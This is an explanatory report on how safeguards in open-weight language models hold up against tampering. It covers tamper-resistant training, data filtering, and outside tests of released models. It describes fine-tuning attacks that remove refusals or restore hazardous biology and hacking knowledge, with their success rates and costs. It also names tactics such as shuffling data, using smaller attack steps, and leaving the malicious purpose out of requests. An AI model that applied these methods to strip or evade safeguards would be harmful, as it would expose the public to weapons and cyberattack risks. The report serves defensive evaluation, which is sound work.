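Here w stands for the weights the developer will publish, and the average covers several attacks. H is a loss that is low if the model is still safe after the attack. R is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities before any attack. The numbers a and b set how much each goal counts, and for biology the researchers set a to 4 and b to 1. Without R, the developer could make H very low by filling the model with noise, which would make it useless to everyone.

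The choice of H matters a great deal. Henderson's team tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa's team did the same, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa's team therefore chose an H that is lowest when the attacked model assigns equal probability to every possible next token, which amounts to guessing.

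TAR starts by adding an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. It then runs 750 cycles, each with five steps:

1. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures H on the attacked copy and computes the gradient of H.
3. It repeats this with other simulated attacks and averages the gradients.
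4. It runs the unattacked model on ordinary text and computes a second gradient, which keeps the model's predictions accurate and its internal activity close to what it was.
5. It discards the attacked copies, combines the two gradients and moves the original weights a small step.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, A(w) = w + d, so that it can apply the gradient found after the attack directly to the starting weights. This avoids tracing how a change in each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which an exact calculation would require. In an invented example, a model has a single weight of 2.0 and an attack moves it to 5.0, so d is 3.0. At 5.0, H falls by about 1 per unit decrease in the weight. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring R, the program lowers the starting weight to 1.9. It then simulates a new attack from there, because the true shift depends on where the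 attack begins.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. Models trained with four rival methods averaged between 61.3% and 66.0% after the attacks.

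This protection reduced the model's scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The researchers acknowledged that the method was less reliable against LoRA, the low-compute form of fine-tuning, and against some settings not used in the simulated attacks.

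Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity, or representations. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains every layer so that its activity on harmful examples resembles random noise, which should leave an attacker little to recover. Representation rerouting is meant to push the activity on harmful requests at right angles to the original pattern, so it no longer leads to a harmful answer. In its developers' tests, a model trained with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But in attacks by Tamirisa's team, harmful requests succeeded 74.5% of the time with RepNoise and 84.8% with rerouting, and neither method did better than ordinary refusal training.

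### Why the early claims fell

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models released by the methods' developers. Their attacks used only fine-tuning, which both methods were meant to withstand, mostly with settings close to the original ones.

The original RepNoise test always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi's team shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The team also reran three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. Tamirisa's team had reported that two failed completely and the other brought the biology score back to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%.

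The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the original teams had not made a measurement error. But an attacker can try several times and needs only one success. If, hypothetically, each run had a 30% chance of success, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

Other small changes also helped the attacks. The attacks became more reliable when Qi's team replaced the developers' fine-tuning programs with a widely used one. Training on the harmless biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone brought back most of the hazardous knowledge.

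When an attack on TAR began with smaller steps, the loss fell smoothly and the model recovered the knowledge. In the original attacks, the first gradients were enormous, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model so badly that the attacker gained nothing, which would explain why TAR had seemed so strong. Tamirisa's team had designed H to avoid protection that lasts only a few steps, but much of TAR's protection still depended on how the attack started.

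Scores also depended on how testers asked the questions. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% when it received the biology questions as bare text, but above 45% when Qi's team put them in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The higher score required no fine-tuning, so the model already had much of the knowledge.

Tamirisa's team found that some of the training data was faulty and released a corrected model, which passed this check. But the corrected model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. It also gave more harmful answers on subjects that TAR had not covered (18.8% on one test, compared with 4.3% before), apparently because adding the new safeguard had weakened the old refusals.

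When Qi and colleagues wrote their critique, the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The final version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and it thanks several of the critics for discussions.

Qi and colleagues see some value in the research, but they want narrower claims. Their example is the TL-15 rating for safes, which means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the rating does not cover a thief with better equipment or more time. A developer could similarly state which kinds of fine-tuning its model withstood, for how long, and how many attempts the testers made.

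### A common test for 21 models

Until recently, each team chose its own attacks and measures, so nobody could reliably compare the methods. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a shared test and ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and five were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and representation rerouting.

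The test uses nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples in different ways, two fine-tune it on harmless data as an honest user might, and one alters its internal activity while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result. The test runs 7,560 trials, far more than the early studies did. This greatly reduces the chance that a defence looks good because its testers happened to pick a weak attack.

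Hossain and colleagues score harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. A result counts only if the attack lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this cap, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. When they removed the cap, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

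Even with the cap, every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging attack usually combined harmful fine-tuning with prompts that set a model's helpfulness against its caution, and it averaged 0.84 across all models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 and the LoRA version 0.81, so an attacker needs no special technique to get nearly the worst result.

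Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference to tamper resistance. After attacks, the finished Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than their pretrained-only versions, but the finished Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful than theirs. This was apparently because the finished Llama 3 models wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

Of the five defended models, the TAR version resisted attacks best. Its worst score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama. But adding TAR reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Failure to follow the required answer format explains 8 of those 27 percentage points, and wrong answers explain the rest. Few developers would accept such a loss for a model that attackers can still push to 0.76. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from the lost capability, because a less capable model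 writes less convincing answers to harmful requests.

CRL, a defence that extends representation rerouting, kept the model's general ability almost intact. It reduced average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against malicious attacks, where the worst harmfulness score was 0.87. Such a method could help a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own letters without accidentally weakening the model's refusals.

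Hossain's team also applied seven defences to each of Llama-3-8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3-8B. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the Instruct model and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Instruct model and had no effect on the other two.

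Developers had designed several of these defences for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. They first tuned each defence's settings against this weaker attack. Booster then reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Instruct model. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence.

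The weak attack resembles a company fine-tuning a model on data that accidentally includes a few harmful examples, and Booster's result on Qwen3-8B would be valuable in that case. But people who misuse open weights can train on harmful examples alone, for as long as they like.

The comparison covers only defences meant to preserve refusals, and most of the models are small. In a limited check with 30 trials per attack, two larger models were no better protected. The same LoRA attack reached 0.86 on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 on a Llama model with 70 billion, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8-billion-weight models from the same families.

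### Simulating longer attacks

If a defence fails because its simulated attacks were too short, longer ones might help. But longer attacks take a lot of compute, because methods such as TAR simulate new attacks for every small update to the published weights. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, a method that reuses each simulated attack many times.

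PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total shift in its weights, d. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to answer harmful requests safely both with and without that shift:

loss = ½ × S(w + d) + ½ × S(w)

S is low if the model gives the safe answer. The program simulates a new 300-step attack every 1,000 training updates, for 15 cycles, so the attacks take 4,500 steps in total. Simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million steps. The whole process took 2.25 hours on the researchers' hardware, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

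The paper supports the shortcut with a mathematical argument. The method estimates how to change the starting weights, and the bound on that estimate's error gets tighter as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. Reusing the shift adds a much smaller term to the bound, as long as the program doesn't reuse it for too long. The experimental results partly fit this argument. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection and those of 300 gave much more, but going beyond 300 brought smaller gains.

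In the main test, the researchers attacked each model with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on examples, a fifth of them harmful. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers to three sets of requests.

| Requests | 1.5 billion weights, ordinary safety training | 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER | 8 billion weights, ordinary safety training | 8 billion weights, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
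| Set 1 | 56.0% | 18.2% | 90.7% | 56.4% |
| Set 2 | 38.8% | 18.1% | 48.3% | 26.0% |
| Set 3 | 58.6% | 26.5% | 91.3% | 55.5% |

PATCHER cut harmful answers from the smaller model, a Qwen, by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of requests. It cut them by between 38% and 46% on the larger model, Llama3-8B, which still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests in two of the sets.

The size of the improvement also depends on who grades the answers. The figures in the table, graded by one AI model, show an average cut of 59% on the smaller model. When four other AI models graded the results, PATCHER still came out ahead, but the average cut was only 22% to 27%. A person who checked a sample of the original grader's decisions disagreed with about a fifth to a quarter of its "harmful" verdicts.

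PATCHER has some of the weaknesses that Qi and colleagues found in earlier methods. Its protection weakened when the attacker used more examples or examples from a different source. Changing one common fine-tuning setting raised the smaller model's average rate of harmful answers to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER's developers reported these failures and suggested simulating a wider range of attacks. PATCHER makes longer simulations practical, but developers still have to guess what attackers will do.

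### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between the resistance that developers claim for these methods and what outsiders can confirm. Papers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attacked these models, the most they could confirm was resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

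Different units may explain part of this gap. A step is one update to the weights, and it can use one example or many. An attack of 300 steps with 32 examples in each uses 9,600 examples, so a claim about "thousands of examples" and a finding of "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. But units do not explain the gap for TAR, whose early claim was stated in steps.

A more important reason is how teams divide their effort. The developers of a defence spend most of their time improving it and then test it against a fixed list of attacks, some of which resemble those it was trained on, whereas an outside team spends its time improving the attack. The two also tend to report different figures. Tamirisa's team averaged over 26 attacks, while Hossain's team also reported the worst result for each model. The worst result matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works,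 and an average of 35% can include a few that recovered nearly everything along with many that failed.

Steps are popular because they are easy to count, but no single measure captures how hard a safeguard is to remove.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the weights | How many examples each update uses, and how much computing a larger model needs |
| Examples or tokens | The amount of training material | Its quality, and how hard it is to obtain |
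| Computing | The calculations the attack requires | Failed attempts, unless the tester includes them |
| Money | The price of that computing | The attacker's time and skill, and future price cuts |
| Effort | The work of finding data, choosing settings and checking the results | Hard to put into numbers, and falls as AI tools improve |

Counting training steps can also mislead because some defences fail against changes that need no training, as *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* shows.

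A developer that reports tamper resistance should therefore give several of these measures together with the number of attempts and the worst result. "Withstood 1,000 steps" tells a hosting company very little. "In 40 attempts costing $600 in total, the best attack restored 90% of the original capability, and it cost $15" tells the company not to rely on the safeguard. (These figures are invented.)

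### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Tamper resistance can be useful even if it is imperfect. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience for difficult technical work, so a safeguard that an expert could break in an hour may still deter them. Honest users also benefit if their fine-tuning is less likely to weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues count protection against such accidents as real progress, provided that developers don't present it as protection against determined attackers.

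A delay can also be useful in itself. If, for the next few years, removing a safeguard costs more than most attackers can pay, governments and companies can use that time to secure networks or screen orders for dangerous DNA.

So far, however, undoing these safeguards takes little time or money. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding suitable training data would be a bigger obstacle. A 2026 essay on biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of undoing the most durable safeguard at about $200 for a model with 7 billion weights. That safeguard, filtering the training data, has held up longer than the methods described here.

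The price of computing is also falling. To keep the cost of an attack above a budget B for t years, while prices fall by a factor of r each year, a safeguard must today cost at least

C = B × rᵗ

to remove. The essay uses estimates from Epoch AI that hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Keeping the cost above $10,000 for three years would require a cost today of about $27,000 if only hardware improves. With both kinds of progress, r is 4.2 and the figure is about $740,000. The higher figure is less certain, because the estimate for algorithms concerns training new models. It may not apply to the cost of fine-tuning a particular model that someone has already downloaded.

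Progress in algorithms matters more for the upper limit on tamper resistance, which is the cost of training an equally capable model without the safeguard. An attacker would have no reason to spend more than that on removing it. The essay's example is Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences at an estimated cost of $10 million. At the faster rate, training an equally capable model would cost about $135,000 in three years. The practical limit is probably lower, since an attacker needs only the training data relevant to the harm.

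Larger models might be better protected because each fine-tuning step costs more. The essay assumes that the cost of removal grows as

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

where N is the number of weights, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights, and k shows how fast the cost rises with size. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, a model with 700 billion would reach the required $27,000 if k were about 1.07, meaning that cost rises slightly faster than size. With 70 billion weights, k would have to be about 2.1. The essay's author knew of no published measurement of k. It could well be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out more of the missing knowledge from related subjects.

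Even if fine-tuning cost $10,000, that might stop few of the people who worry biosecurity experts most. A group that can pay for a laboratory and materials can probably pay for fine-tuning too. Lack of skill is also becoming less of a barrier, since AI agents can do more and more of the engineering.

A safeguard also has to be hard enough to remove that it deters even the most capable people who would share the result, because once one of them publishes a copy without the safeguard, everyone else can download it. This matters less if the safeguard blocks specialised knowledge that few people want to restore, or if hosting sites remove such copies quickly enough to keep them from casual users. Many hobbyists want a version of a popular general model that never refuses, and they have no harmful purpose that would lead them to keep it private.

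Tamper-resistant training is still worth adding if it barely affects ordinary abilities, because it can protect honest users from accidents and slow down some abusers. But it is a poor reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without it. Before relying on it that way, a developer would need outside testers to confirm that the best attack costs more than a capable group would pay. No training method tested so far has come close to meeting that standard.

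## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, which researchers call data filtering. Users can switch off input and output filters, but data filtering changes what the weights contain. In experiments on biology, it has withstood far more fine-tuning than the defences developers add after pretraining. Its main weakness is that a user can give the model the missing information. Hacking knowledge is also among the hardest to filter out.

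### Why missing knowledge is hard to restore

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Fine-tuning has to teach a model much more if the model never learned the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer contains 40 tokens that depend on specialised knowledge. A model that knows the subject might give each of these tokens a probability of 0.7 once it stops refusing, which adds about 14 to the loss in total. If the model never learned the subject, the probability might be 0.01 per token, and the total would be about 184.

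The attacker's examples also reinforce one another less when the goal is to restore filtered knowledge than when it is to remove refusals. An example that teaches one laboratory fact does little to teach another, so the attacker needs documents covering most of what the developer removed.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

To test this, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and the same design, and only the training data differed. The researchers tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless questions on neighbouring topics. Their full filter has two stages:

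1. A program searches every document for technical terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 91% of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The program removes those above a set threshold. Public-health advice can mention pathogens repeatedly and still pass.

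The first stage is a simple word search, so it takes very little computing. The second used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

The researchers trained the models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialised text. They compared two versions of the filter. The strong version used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the specialised text. The weak version filtered the general text the same way but used both stages on the specialised text, removing 4.96% of it. Both versions removed a lot of harmless material, because the researchers preferred that to missing something dangerous. They repeated some of the remaining documents in the filtered training data so that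 every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Filtering caused no clear loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to complete biology statements without seeing a list of answers. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes rule out wrong answers without knowing the right one. On those questions, representation rerouting, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity, suppressed biology knowledge more than filtering did.

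The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tampered with the models by fine-tuning each one for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this tampering as the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text unrelated to biology quickly undid representation rerouting but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that customises a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

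In a University of Oxford announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since the attacks restored some of the knowledge. The researchers also acknowledge in the paper that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, at little extra cost.

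O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part for an attacker is finding good training material. The documents they used in their attacks belong to a research collection that, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would not need the test questions but would need truly dangerous documents, which are harder to find and take more expertise to select. The $200 estimate for undoing data filtering, from the essay on tamper resistance, is therefore a poor guide to the total cost for an attacker who has to collect the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent collecting such data relates to the damage it does.

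The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models that had not been trained as chat assistants. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the questions correctly on a public biology test, so even that model was far from expert.

### Giving the model the missing documents

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could read the summary. When the researchers supplied the summary with each question, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

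Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the combination withstood the full range of attacks better than either defence alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents, which anyone who downloads the weights can do.

In 2025, the researchers argued that this weakness was not too worrying because a person who can find the dangerous documents could read them without the model's help, so the model would add little. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, writing that he had based his view too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He says AI agents now speed up his own experiments tremendously, even though he can write the code himself. By the same reasoning, a model could greatly help an attacker who already has the relevant papers by planning the work and explaining why a step failed.

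O'Brien now calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the 2025 paper gave "a too rosy picture". He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks a lasting solution would stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

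Current models can also take in far more text at once. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro can work with a million tokens, enough for several long books. An attacker can supply that much material in a prompt without training the model.

A more capable model might also work out some of what the developer removed. One reader of O'Brien's summary of the study objected that a model with general scientific knowledge and good reasoning could reconstruct the dangerous parts, and that preventing this would damage the abilities that make it useful. The experiment cannot settle this because its models were too weak to do much reasoning. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmless documents that pass a filter can still produce unsafe abilities. They cite studies in which language models combined scattered information from their training data into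 general knowledge.

### Why filtering seemed to do little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company removed hazardous biosecurity material using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the smaller datasets, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two were about equally good at general science and mathematics. OpenAI trained o4-mini to stop refusing so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

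If halving the data had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that filtering brought no easy gains.

The most likely reason this result differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance* is the amount of relevant material left in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact appears in 200 documents and a model needs to see it about 20 times to learn it. Halving the data leaves 100 documents, which is still more than enough, while a filter that catches 99% of the original 200 leaves only 2. Halving whole biology datasets also removes harmless and dangerous documents in equal proportion.

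O'Brien and colleagues' comparison is also better controlled, because they changed only the training data. OpenAI compared two separately developed models, so some other difference in their training could have hidden an effect. OpenAI used this comparison to judge the halving, so it provides little evidence about the filters from GPT-4o.

Filtering may also be less effective for larger models, which tend to learn more from each example. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested has more than 15 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that works on a small research model could fail on a larger commercial one.

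OpenAI also suggested that if twice as much biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. That is plausible for general biology data, but it doesn't follow for the hazardous documents that OpenAI's filters removed, which an attacker would be more likely to choose.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic found, as *Deep Ignorance* did, that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. These two positive results outweigh the one weak comparison, at least for thorough filtering of a well-defined scientific subject. But none of the three shows how well a thoroughly filtered model as capable as the best of 2026 would resist a well-equipped attacker.

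### Models trained on biological sequences

Evo 2's developers trained the open-weight model on DNA but left out the sequences of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. In their tests, the finished model did poorly on tasks involving these viruses, which suggested that the filtering had worked.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viral sequences. They held others back to test how far the learning would carry over. When the held-back viruses were close relatives of those in the fine-tuning data, a small amount of training was enough for the model to predict their sequences about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in its original training. With more distant relatives, the model improved much more slowly, and in one of two tests it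 did not improve significantly even after far more training.

The researchers also tested how well Evo 2 could predict the effects of genetic changes. Fine-tuning brought its performance close to that of a comparable model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Some of the relevant information was already present in Evo 2's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the released model had learned more than its poor scores suggested.

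These results don't show that Evo 2 is dangerous. Even after fine-tuning, its predictions agreed only weakly with laboratory measurements, with a correlation below 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wei and colleagues describe the model's abilities as limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". They tested only one model and not every kind of harmful ability.

Filtering has two problems here that it did not have in *Deep Ignorance*. Living things share much of their biology, so a model can learn something about the removed sequences from the ones that remain. The removed data is also easy to find. Wei and colleagues used only public datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker to struggle to collect good documents. Filtering protects a model best when the removed material is hard to obtain and clearly different from what remains.

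### Dangers that depend on behaviour or general skill

Removing rude or hateful text from the training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn rude or hateful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered this way and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. In some earlier studies, the filtered models were less resistant to certain hostile prompts.

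The researchers suspect that filtering works better against harmful knowledge than against harmful behaviour. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results so far, and it implies that filtering will do little against fraud, since a scam message mostly requires fluent and persuasive writing.

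Ideally, developers would separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the Inkling models, made this one of its research aims in July 2026. It particularly hopes to reduce dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, either by choosing the pretraining data carefully or by further training afterwards. The company calls this an active research question, not an established solution.

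Cybersecurity is a harder case because much of the danger comes from general programming skill. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and test a correction has most of the skills needed to find and exploit a flaw. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would ruin the model for software development, one of its most valuable uses. Even material about attacks is useful to defenders, so the developer of Tern-70B, an invented model, left it in the training data.

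Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that partial removal may achieve little. The company said in October 2026 that it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data before releasing the weights. It had also trained a version without these cuts, which makes their effect unusually easy to see. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws.

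| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. On a general coding test, the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, so it kept much of the skill that hacking requires. The UK AI Security Institute later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which also suggests that the model kept much of this skill.

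The result looks better in terms of marginal risk. Moonshot said that it did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. Moonshot can fairly claim to have met its modest aim on this measure.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was also not a test of filtering from the start of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that it uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts could not remove what the base had already learned about hacking. Filtering the pretraining data might achieve more, but it would have to leave ordinary programming ability intact, which Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

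Readers who saw only a headline such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) could easily think the model was now poor at hacking. O'Brien writes that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of safetywashing, because its own results look weak and the headlines left that out. But Moonshot did publish the figures, and the comparison with the unfiltered version allowed outsiders to see how weak the effect was.

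### What to disclose about data filtering

The statement "We filtered hazardous content from the training data" could describe the thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance*, the halving in gpt-oss or the late cuts in Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported looking into filtering, but that the public did not know the details of their methods or how well those methods worked.

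The table shows what the developer of Tern-70B could publish about filtering for biology. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Entry for Tern-70B |
|---|---|
| Topics | Methods for making or altering dangerous pathogens. General biology, medicine and public-health advice stay in. |
| Stage of training | Pretraining and all later training. |
| Amount removed | 2.1% of documents. Filtering used 0.9% as much computing as training. |
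| Error rates | In a sample labelled by biologists, the filter missed 4% of dangerous documents and removed 2% of harmless ones. The sample was in English only. |
| Effect of filtering | Two small models, trained with and without the filter, scored 33% and 61% on a test where guessing scores 25%. |
| After fine-tuning | Tern-70B scored 35% as released. The best of 40 attacks, costing up to $2,000 each, raised this to 52%. |
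| With documents supplied | 70% when the request included the relevant papers. |

Readers can tell little about a filter from the amount of data it removes unless they also know its error rates. Suppose that 1,000 out of every million documents are dangerous. With the error rates in the table, the filter removes 960 of them along with 19,980 harmless ones, for a total of 20,940, or 2.1% of the data. Fewer than one in twenty of the removed documents were dangerous. A much worse filter could remove the same 2.1% while missing half of the dangerous documents.

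The dangerous documents a filter misses may be enough for the model to learn the subject, and removing harmless ones may make the model less useful to doctors and biologists. Error rates can also vary by language, so a filter tested only in English may miss the same information in Russian or Chinese. Developers have good reason to measure both kinds of error before training, because otherwise they may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long and expensive run.

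Measuring the effect of filtering requires an unfiltered model for comparison, and few developers can afford to train a large model twice. Developers can reasonably compare two small models instead, if they say the result may not hold at full size. Low scores on the released version are not enough, as Evo 2 shows, so developers should still test the full-size model after fine-tuning and with dangerous documents supplied. Neither test requires a second training run.

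A developer should show the removed documents and the exact list of search terms only to vetted reviewers, because both would help someone restore the missing knowledge.

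## What happened to safeguards after models were released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test its safeguards without relying on the developer's account. They can also see some of what others do with the weights, because many people publish their modified copies and the software they build on them. In 2026, government testers found that leading open-weight models would work on cyberattacks even when unmodified, and a survey counted more than 12,000 repositories (download pages for a model or dataset) connected with removing safeguards. The evidence of misuse is strongest for sexual images of real people and much weaker for hacking and terrorism.

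### Outside tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests of how the model, released in June 2026, responded to requests for help with hacking.

In the first test, CAISI sent 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and it kept refusing when CAISI used whichever of 30 publicly known tricks worked best against it. The second test had ten longer tasks. CAISI gave the model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch for it, and asked the model to build the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns per task and never refused.

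The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. The first set stated a bad purpose, while the second described work that professional security researchers also do. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request doesn't mention a malicious aim. An attacker can therefore get this kind of help without fine-tuning GLM-5.2, by leaving out the reason for asking. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten without a refusal about 6% of the time. But even that refusal rate would give little protection against someone who can ask again.

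GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result doesn't show how useful they would be.

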